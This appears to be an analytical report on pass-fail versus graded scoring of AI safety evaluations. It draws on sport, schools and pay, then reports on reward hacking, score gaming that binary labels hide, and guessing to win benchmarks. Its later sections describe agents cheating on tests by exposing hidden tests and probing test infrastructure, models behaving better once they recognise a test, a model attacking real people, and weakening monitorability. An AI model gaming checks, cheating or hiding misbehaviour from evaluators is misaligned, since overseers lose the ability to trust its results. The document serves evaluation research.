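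The researchers should also choose the cut-off, the curve and the penalty before they see any outcomes. OpenAI's study shows why. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release. It later revised them to make the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. With the revised forecasts, the advantage over the hard prompts had a p-value of 0.006. The team then found and corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, and the p-value rose to 0.047. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmed because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

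GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes having developers predict how a model will do on evaluations they haven't seen, with a judge to mark the predictions. Researchers could adapt this to compare pass-fail verdicts with graded scores by showing some forecasters only the verdicts from an earlier test and others the full scores, then checking whose predictions were better. This would also show whether people use the extra detail well or read too much into small differences.

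A back-test against real use has a further problem, which more data on released models won't solve. If a developer releases only the models that pass, every model with a record in use has the same verdict, so the verdict can't predict any difference between them, however well it kept dangerous models off the market. The score can still vary among the released models, but over a narrower range, which usually makes it look less predictive than it is. Researchers would need outcomes for models that failed. They could get some from use inside the company, or estimate them by replaying past conversations through an unreleased model, as far as the replays match real use.

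## Are graded scores easier to game? Sport, schools and pay

A graded score that predicts well in a back-test may stop doing so once customers and regulators start to reward developers for it, because developers may game the score by improving the number without making the model safer. Defenders of pass-fail verdicts argue that graded scores give developers more reason to do this. If every tenth of a percentage point counts, a developer always gains by making its harmful-response rate look lower. Under a 5% limit, a developer whose model scores 3% has already passed and has no reason to cheat.

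The developer, the training process or the model under test could game an evaluation. The developer chooses which tests to run, how often to rerun them and which results to publish. Training adjusts the model to earn a higher reward, based only on the number the developer supplies. If that number is a graded score with a flaw, training may exploit the flaw (reward hacking), even if the public sees only a pass or fail. The model under test may detect the evaluation and behave better than it would in use. It can do so whether or not anyone later converts its responses to a pass or fail, although a model that had information about the cut-off could adjust its behaviour to score just inside it.

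Coaches, teachers and managers know the rules and stand to gain from them, so their behaviour is evidence mainly about developers.

### College football drops the margin

The Bowl Championship Series (BCS) began in 1998 to match the top two US college football teams in a title game. It combined polls with computer ratings, some of which rated teams higher for winning by more points. Coaches complained, and in July 2001 the BCS reduced the weight given to margin of victory, partly by dropping a rating that depended heavily on it. Rosenblatt (2001), in *BCS Tweaks Formula For Choosing Teams For Its Title Game*, reported that four of the eight remaining ratings ignored margins and that the other four gave almost no credit for excessive ones.

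This compromise lasted one season. On 25 June 2002 the BCS removed margins from its computer ratings altogether, to stop teams running up the score. Two rating makers left because they would not drop the margin, according to *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula* (Rosenblatt, 2002). In 2001, the ratings that used margins had placed Oregon between sixth and eighth, while those that ignored them had it second or third. Without margins, Oregon would probably have played for the title instead of Nebraska.

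The evidence that teams had been running up scores is mostly testimony. Rosenblatt reports coaches' concerns but gives no count of lopsided games before or after the changes. Tommy Bowden, then Clemson's coach, welcomed the 2001 reform in comments published by Clemson Tigers, the university's athletics site. He said that few coaches knew the formulas, but that they generally felt a bigger win would move them up.

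The ban also left much of the incentive in place. Computer ratings made up only a quarter of the BCS standings in 2002, and poll voters could still see the scores. The Sports Economist's *College Coaches Running up the Score* argues that voters look at margins, especially coaches with little time to follow other teams' games. In 2010 Oklahoma's coach admitted trying to limit the margin of a defeat because voters would see it. Even a careful count of blowouts might therefore have found little change after 2002.

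### What the ban cost in prediction

Ashburn and Colvert (2006) write in *A Bayesian Mean-Value Approach with a Self-Consistently Determined Prior Distribution* that, mathematically, the ban reduced each game to one bit of information. A season of about 3,600 games then supplied only 450 bytes to rank some 700 teams, roughly as much text as one verse of the US national anthem.

BCS officials did not dispute that they were discarding information. Their executive director said the commissioners had decided "the price was too high in terms of sportsmanship", according to the Associated Press' *Throw Out The Scores?* (2010). They banned margins of victory because of how rewarding them might affect the games, and did not claim that margins had stopped predicting results. The ban is therefore weaker evidence for the objection to graded scores than it first appears.

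The limited evidence suggests that predictions got worse without margins. In *College Football Rankings*, Martinich (2002) tested the BCS's ten ranking schemes on the 1999 and 2000 seasons, when teams still had a reason to run up scores. Almost all were equally accurate, and Martinich warned that banning margins could make the BCS less likely to pick the best teams. Jeff Sagarin, who supplied one of the official ratings, published versions with and without margins. Bleacher Report's *Why Jeff Sagarin Doesn't Deserve to Have a Hand in the BCS* quotes him as saying that the version without margins predicted upcoming games less accurately. Barrow and colleagues found that college football ratings in general also predicted less accurately without margins.

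*The Overtake and Feedback (OAF) algorithm* (Trono, 2013) counts correct picks in 314 end-of-season bowl games from 2002 to 2011. The six official ratings, none of which used victory margins, picked 169 to 181 winners, while the Las Vegas betting line picked 201. Margins probably don't explain all of that gap, since the betting line can also reflect injuries and anything else bettors know.

Scoring by margin can also reward the wrong thing. The baseball analyst Voros McCracken agrees that margins improve estimates of a team's quality, but he objects to basing awards on them because a one-point win and a one-point loss would get nearly the same rating. An average severity score has a similar weakness, since a developer could offset one answer containing a complete weapon recipe by making many slightly bad answers a little better.

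Makers of rating systems may have gamed a graded score. A popular website ranked their systems by how closely each agreed with the average of all the systems, and the BCS reportedly consulted it when choosing which to use. Ashburn and Colvert point out that this gave makers a reason to tune their systems towards the average. In 2000, the systems that agreed most with the average also tended to rank fewer teams above opponents that had beaten them. By 2005, among the leading systems, those that agreed most with the average tended to rank more teams this way. Tuning would produce this pattern, but Ashburn and Colvert could not verify the cause.

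### A cap that left the margin in

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) introduced its NET rating in 2018 to help choose teams for the college basketball tournament. One component was scoring margin, capped at 10 points per game. The NCAA set the cap to avoid encouraging teams to run up the score once the outcome was certain, according to CBS Sports' *The NCAA Tournament committee will select and seed teams*. In May 2020 it dropped the capped margin and two measures of winning percentage, saying this would "increase accuracy and simplify" the rating, as CBS Sports' *NCAA announces changes to 'simplify' formula for college basketball's NET ratings* reported.

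The NCAA still counted margins, however. Its rating had always included net efficiency, which is points scored per possession minus points conceded per possession, with no cap. CBS Sports' *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings used to build the March* describes this as margin under another name and reports that the 2020 change made it the most heavily weighted part of the formula.

The NCAA maintains that scoring margin is not a factor in its NET rankings and that they don't encourage running up the score (McGuire, 2025, *How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?*). Counting points per possession removes the advantage of simply playing faster, but a late basket still counts. If a team plays 31 games of 70 possessions each, one extra two-point basket all season adds 0.09 points per 100 possessions, which supports the argument in On3's *How the NCAA's analytic formulas allow college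 basketball teams to game the* that a single late score hardly matters. Winning ten games by 35 points instead of 20 adds 6.9 points per 100 possessions, before any adjustment for opponents.

Coaches notice that the margin of victory affects their ranking. The Next (2025), which covers women's basketball, reports that Colorado rose from 65th to 57th the day after a 35-point win, and that Seton Hall fell from 57th to 71st after losing by 60. Most of the coaches it spoke to said they resisted running up the score, mainly to protect their best players. Baylor's coach rested the starters for nearly all of a fourth quarter and let a 38-point lead shrink to 22. Columbia's coach doubted that anyone ignores the rating, especially a team on the edge of qualifying. These cases show an incentive, but a 35-point win is also evidence that a team is good, so a rise in the ranking doesn't prove that anyone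 gamed it.

### Pupils near the line

The best evidence that cut-offs also distort effort comes from schools. Under the No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), US states judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. A school's count rose when a pupil moved from just below the standard to just above it, but not when a pupil far below it or already above it made an equal gain.

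*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago's public schools after NCLB was introduced in 2002 and after a similar local reform in 1996. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how much results changed for different groups. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range. The weakest pupils did not score higher in either subject, and there was only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest. The standard's difficulty varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that the level officials chose determined which pupils received teachers' time.

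In slides on the study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a teacher from a press article: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers also crossed off pupils who would have passed if tested the next day, and focused on the rest.

The pupils in the middle may really have learned more, so this isn't strictly gaming. It is more like a developer fixing only the failures near a cut-off. The share of proficient pupils, like a harmful-response rate, is a graded score built from pass-fail labels. A developer judged on its harmful-response rate gains by making a borderline answer harmless, but gains nothing by reducing complete dangerous instructions to partial ones that the judge still labels harmful. Grading the severity of responses would correct this, but publishing the rate instead of a verdict would not.

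### Bonuses and straight-line pay

Many companies pay managers a bonus for reaching a target. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that this destroys value because managers lie when the company sets the target and then game their results to reach it. Suppose a manager earns a £1,000 bonus for 100 sales in a year and has made 98 by December. Bringing two January sales forward earns the whole bonus but adds nothing to the company's total. A manager who has already made 105 would do better to delay the next few sales and count them towards next year's target.

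Jensen's remedy is a purely linear bonus, which Management And Accounting Web summarises as rewarding people for what they do, regardless of what they said they could do. At £10 per sale, bringing a sale forward from January to December adds £10 to one year's bonus and takes £10 from the next, so the manager gains nothing overall. The manager also has no target to negotiate down. But at every level of performance, the manager can still earn £10 by inventing a sale.

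Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, prove that linear pay is the best possible scheme under certain conditions. The worker acts repeatedly over time and has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that a given gamble is equally unattractive however rich the worker is. The employer counts how often various events occur, and the best pay is a linear function of those counts. Part of the reason is that a worker with many possible actions can exploit a complicated formula, for example by coasting after reaching a target, whereas linear pay rewards an extra sale equally on any day.

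A simple version of the model also shows how strong the incentive should be. Let output be effort plus noise with variance σ², let effort e cost the worker ce²/2, and let r measure risk aversion. If the worker receives a share β of output, the best share is

β = 1 / (1 + rcσ²).

The noisier a performance measure is, the less pay should depend on it. By the same reasoning, a regulator should attach weaker rewards to a harmful-response rate measured on 100 prompts than to one measured on 10,000.

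Linear pay has a different problem when a job includes work that nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), workers divide their attention among several tasks and find a given total equally hard however they divide it. A reward for a measured task therefore gives them a reason to move time to it from unmeasured ones. For example, a factory worker paid per item may neglect the machine's upkeep. Rewards can also lead to cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

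This result is the strongest support for the objection to graded scores. If a developer is rewarded for each tenth of a point on one benchmark, it has a lasting reason to neglect harms that the benchmark leaves out. With a pass-fail limit, that reason ends once the model has passed, though the developer isn't rewarded for addressing those other harms.

### Gaming the 5% rule

Under the 5% rule, cutting a model's rate of harmful answers from 5.2% to 4.9% changes the verdict, and on 1,000 prompts that is a difference of three answers. Cutting the rate from 4.9% to 0.5% leaves the verdict unchanged, although over a million similar requests it would prevent about 44,000 harmful answers, compared with 3,000 for the smaller cut.

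Without improving the model, the developer of model C, whose true rate is 5.2%, could run the test three times on fresh prompts and publish the best result, which would give it about an 80% chance of a pass. This would also distort a graded score, but it would do less damage to a forecast. The best of three runs would average about 4.6%, so readers would underestimate the rate by 0.6 points, whereas readers who saw only a pass would mistake a failing model for a passing one. For model B, at 4.8%, the score would be distorted more than the verdict, because the best of three runs would average about 4.2%, while the verdict would usually still be a pass, which is correct.

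How many developers would cheat depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose the limit for a pass is 5%, a pass is worth 100 units of money, and dishonestly lowering the measured rate by a tenth of a percentage point costs 5. Only developers with a rate between 5% and 7% would then gain by cheating. Under a graded score, no developer would gain by cheating if each tenth of a point were worth 4 units, but all of them would if it were worth 6. A graded score is therefore easier to game when the rewards for it are large, while developers close to the limit always have a reason to cheat if a pass is valuable.

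### Changing what earns credit

A regulator or customer can reward a graded score without giving every point equal credit. The table compares five hypothetical rules. The units differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Credit for 5.2% to 4.9% | Credit for 4.9% to 0.5% | Credit for 0.5% to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 5% | 1 pass | 0 | 0 |
| Equal credit for every point | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
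| Equal credit, but none below 1% | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Penalty equal to the rate squared | 3.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 |
| Cut-offs at 5%, 2% and 1% | 1 grade | 2 grades | 0 |

A cap stops rewarding improvements that may be too small to matter or to measure. It works only if no uncapped version of the score earns credit elsewhere, as net efficiency did in the NET rating. Reducing credit gradually avoids a sudden cutoff. Under the squared penalty, going from 5.5% to 5% earns seven times as much credit as going from 1% to 0.5%, so a developer with a safe model has little to gain from lowering the rate further.

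Using several cut-offs gives people more points at which to game a score, but they gain less by crossing each one. C-SAIL, a research centre on school standards, recommends an index with as many performance categories as possible, and more weight on pupils' growth than on their current level. The extra categories would suit AI evaluations well, but rewarding growth would suit them less, because a developer could earn credit by following a dangerous model with a slightly less dangerous one.

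Another option is to publish only the verdict and give the score to auditors or forecasters. Developers would still have an incentive to game a secret score, since they would know that lower rates look better. Bowden's colleagues had the same incentive under formulas that few of them knew, and Seton Hall's coach complained in 2025 that nobody could say whether the NET's margin had a limit. Private scores protect against gaming only if the people who see them don't use them to reward the developer. Outsiders would also be unable to check the verdict.

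In college football, Sagarin and Kenneth Massey, another rating maker, gave the BCS ratings that ignored victory margins but also published ratings that included them. In one week of 2010, Auburn, which had won several close games, ranked first in Sagarin's margin-free rating and 15th in the one based on scores. The BCS used the margin-free rating, but anyone forecasting Auburn's next game could also consult the score-based one. A regulator could likewise base its decision on the 5% limit while the developer publishes the measured rate. Customers might still reward a lower rate, as poll voters rewarded bigger wins.

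None of these rules covers harms that a test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that if a person's measured work crowds out their unmeasured work, an employer can give the two to different people. A developer could likewise have one team lower the benchmark rate and another, with no stake in that rate, look for dangers the benchmark misses.

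## Gaming of scores in AI training and testing

An AI model can learn to game its score without any motive to do so, unlike a coach who knows the ranking formula and runs up the score to improve the team's ranking. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher reward, which may include flattery, padding or a trick that confuses the judge.

### What a graded reward adds to training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One common method, GRPO, has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the rewards within that group. If all the rewards are equal, the prompt provides no training signal. If the model has a 1% chance of passing a hard task, a group of 16 responses will contain no passes 85% of the time, and a pass-fail reward will then provide no signal. A graded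 reward would usually differ among the 16 responses, so it would provide a signal at almost every step.

Training can raise scores by exploiting a flaw in the judge as easily as by improving the answers. Suppose flattery slightly raises every score the judge gives, and the scores follow a bell curve. A graded reward rises by the full amount, while a pass-fail reward changes only when flattery lifts a response over the cut-off. Relative to the random variation in each reward, flattery's effect on the pass-fail reward is e times its effect on the graded reward, where e is the factor in Cohen's formula. With the cut-off 2 standard deviations above the mean, e is 0.362, and training on the pass-fail reward needs about 7.6 times as many responses to pick up flattery as reliably as training on the graded reward. With the cut-off at the mean, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

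The same arithmetic applies to a small genuine improvement, so the cut-off slows gaming and learning by the same factor. Graded scores make gaming worse when a model can exploit the judge's flaws more easily than it can improve its answers, which depends on the judge.

### Over-optimising a reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when training optimises a language model too far against a flawed graded reward. Asking people to rate every response would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, a model trained to score responses, in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of responses labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

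One way to optimise was best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far each had moved the model from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward closely followed

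d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy's own score keeps going up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, to take invented values, the best choice is to pick from about 150 responses, and picking from 10,000 loses about a fifth of the gain. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell.

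A pass-fail proxy would limit how far this kind of selection can diverge from the original model. If 5% of responses pass and the selector picks one of them at random, the divergence can't exceed log 20, or about 3, whether there are 100 responses to choose from or 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because many different models could pass every time, and some of them are very far from the original.

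Developers now often take the reward from a judge that scores outputs against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) describes a method in which the judge marks each criterion yes or no and the reward is the share met. The paper cites earlier work in which such rewards rose while the intended behaviour stagnated or got worse, so pass-fail labels haven't prevented over-optimisation.

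Cole's own experiments had mixed results. A small language model answered maths and science questions, and a larger one judged each answer on seven criteria, including presentation and soundness. Selecting answers for presentation alone raised the presentation score by 6.2 percentage points and accuracy by 5.7, so a crude reward can still improve accuracy. Picking the best of several answers with a weak judge raised that judge's score by 0.156, but accuracy was only 0.5 points higher than with a random pick, and the 95% interval for that difference ran from −3.1 to 4.7. In longer training, the model's text lost coherence after about 40 steps even when the reward was the average of all seven criteria, though this may have been ordinary instability and not gaming.

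### Gaming that a verdict can't show

Cole's main argument is that pass-fail labels make some gaming invisible. Picture each label as a hidden score, S, compared with a cut-off, τ. Now let training move every score towards or away from the cut-off in proportion to its distance:

S′ = τ + k(S − τ), with k greater than 0.

Cole calls this a stretch. The responses may have changed a great deal, but scores above the cut-off stay above it and scores below stay below, so no label changes. Any statistic calculated from the labels, including how often the criteria agree, also stays the same.

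A middle grade adds a second cut-off, and the stretch moves any score that sits at it. Suppose hidden scores on one criterion have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, full marks need a score above 2, and half marks need a score above 0. Stretching the scores by a factor of 1.5 around the upper cut-off changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 3.

| Grade | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
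|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 31% | 31% |
| Partially met | 38% | 26% |
| Not met | 31% | 43% |

The pass rate is 31% both times, but an evaluator who uses three grades instead of pass-fail labels can see that the failures have become worse. A harmful-response rate can hide the same kind of change if the judge gives partial and full help the same label.

Cole proves that a third grade on each criterion reveals every stretch under a Gaussian model, in which the scores on all the criteria jointly follow bell curves. If the share of responses above a cut-off hasn't changed, the cut-off is still the same number of standard deviations from the mean. Three grades have two fixed cut-offs, and if this holds for both, the distance between them is also the same number of standard deviations as before. The standard deviation therefore can't have changed, so the mean can't have either. More grades would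 reveal nothing further about stretches, but a stretch of any criterion left as pass-fail could go undetected.

To test this on realistic scores, Cole fitted the model to 8,192 early responses in each of two subjects, maths and science, and stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. All 14 resulting stretches were undetectable with two grades but detectable with three. With three grades and 1,024 responses, a statistical test at the 5% level had at least 96.5% power to detect each one.

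The result of 14 out of 14 is expected, because it follows from the theorem, and Cole presents it as a check on the theory. The experiment also shows how large the effect is. The 96.5% is a best case, since the test was given the exact distribution of grades before and after the stretch. An evaluator monitoring a real training run would have to estimate both. The judge's standards would also have to stay fixed, and in Cole's data the cut-offs drifted by more than chance would explain.

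Cole constructed all the stretches, and also looked for gaming that ordinary training might produce by itself. In ten training runs, the reward favoured presentation and penalised soundness. The grades from all ten departed from the pattern that the model predicts for honest improvement, which would have warned an evaluator. Four searches through existing responses found no attack that was exactly hidden in the grades. One raised the reward by 3.1 points while accuracy fell by 4.4, close to the 5-point loss that Cole had set as the standard for harm. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model of honest improvement predicted the grades less accurately than an assumption that nothing had changed.

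One kind of exploit cannot be detected from scores alone, however fine the scale. If a polished or flattering style raises the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects overall quality, the scores look the same as if the model had improved. Cole constructed two models whose grades matched in all 2,187 combinations of three grades on seven criteria, although their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Telling such models apart requires outside evidence, such as correct answers, an independent judge or a person reading the responses.

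Cole shows that a third grade makes some gaming easier to detect, but this doesn't necessarily make a score harder to game. Partial credit also has a weakness, because a model that half-met every criterion would earn 0.5, more than one that fully met 40% of them and missed the rest. A developer can avoid this by training on pass-fail rewards and using the grades only for monitoring, but the model would then learn more slowly.

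### Guessing on pass-fail tests

Some gaming comes directly from pass-fail scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that tests reward this kind of guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

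A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each of 1,000 questions will, on average, score 20% and give 800 wrong answers if it guesses every time. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it scores 0%. Another model that answers 200 questions correctly and declines the other 800 also scores 20%, but it gives no wrong answers. A forecaster who sees only the accuracy cannot distinguish this model from the one that guesses.

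A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess when unsure. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, the expected score from answering with probability p of being right is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level t, the evaluator sets k to t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score with a 20% chance | Expected score with an 80% chance |
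|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the instructions for each question. A single model could then score best at every confidence level, because it could adjust when it declines to answer. If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, developers have to choose between a cautious model and a bold one without knowing which will score better. (For a required confidence of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

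"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its criteria may still place an admission of ignorance below a fairly good answer that contains invented facts. A scale with more grades helps only if it ranks admitting ignorance above inventing facts.

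The argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not how many false statements it causes. Kalai and colleagues give a separate reason to expect errors even before any testing. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

### Cheating during a test

AI agents can cheat as well as guess. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of increasingly difficult software tasks. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted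 the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure is roughly level with that of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is more than 20 times as high. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

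METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. Evaluators can reach a verdict without a reliable score if the model is far from the threshold and they have other evidence. If the limit had been 50 hours on this test alone, the model would have passed or failed depending on how METR treated cheating.

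Labelling each run as solved honestly, solved by cheating, or failed would help forecasters more than labelling it pass or fail. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was 26.1%. For some models, cheating inflated the pass rate as much as fivefold. Strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more with them. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

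Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating. Asking only whether a model ever cheats would therefore hardly distinguish them, but their rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest rate, 12.6%, but the highest in METR's tests. METR warns that the rate depends partly on how the instructions are worded. With 475 runs per model, chance could also account for the differences between the three OpenAI models.

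### Models that recognise a test

If someone notices that a model cheated in a run, an evaluator can relabel that run. But when a model behaves well because it recognises the test, there is no misbehaviour to relabel. In a pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model comes from a different test and counts only transcripts in which the awareness shaped a choice, which is a stronger sign than considering the possibility. Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of that effect.

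*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. It used a honeypot, a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days' work, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

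A simple formula shows how much damage such behaviour could do. Let q be the share of test prompts on which the model recognises the test, a its rate of harmful responses on those prompts, and u its rate on the rest. The evaluator measures

qa + (1 − q)u.

If the model seldom suspects a test in real use, its misbehaviour rate there will be close to u. Suppose model C, which failed the 5% rule, has a true rate of 5.2% in use, but recognises 96% of test prompts and never misbehaves on those. Its measured rate would be 0.04 × 5.2%, or about 0.2%, the same as model A's. Model C would wrongly pass, and its graded score would be too low by a factor of 25.

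More testing wouldn't help, because a test of 100,000 prompts would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. With 2 harmful responses in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, far below 5.2%. A forecaster told only that the model passed could still believe the true rate was just under the limit, but a score of 0.2% could persuade them to rule that out.

The evaluator could look separately at the prompts where the model showed no sign of recognising the test, but only 40 of the 1,000 would remain. Two harmful responses in 40 are compatible with any rate from 0.6% to 17%. Those 40 prompts would also be unusual, presumably the most realistic. Adding a line to a random half of the runs, as in the honeypot experiment, gives a cleaner estimate of how much recognition changes behaviour. The evaluator must report a rate for each half, because a model that passed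 in both could still have behaved very differently between them.

A low cheating rate on one benchmark can also make a model look much more honest than another that behaves similarly elsewhere. On the benchmark that peralice was helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But peralice's impression was that in other settings Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

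Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. AISI reconstructed the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that in the reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on grounds that don't hold up, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves less weight, because both a safe model and a merely cautious one would show it.

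AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests related to the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or test awareness. A graded score can measure the size of the improvement, but it can't establish which explanation is right.

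Evaluators often look for the answer in the text a model writes while it reasons, which is where Mythos 5.2's suspicions appeared. That method may be becoming less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests before release, many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

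METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because if OpenAI and METR could catch this much, they would probably also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Checking this, according to METR, would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.
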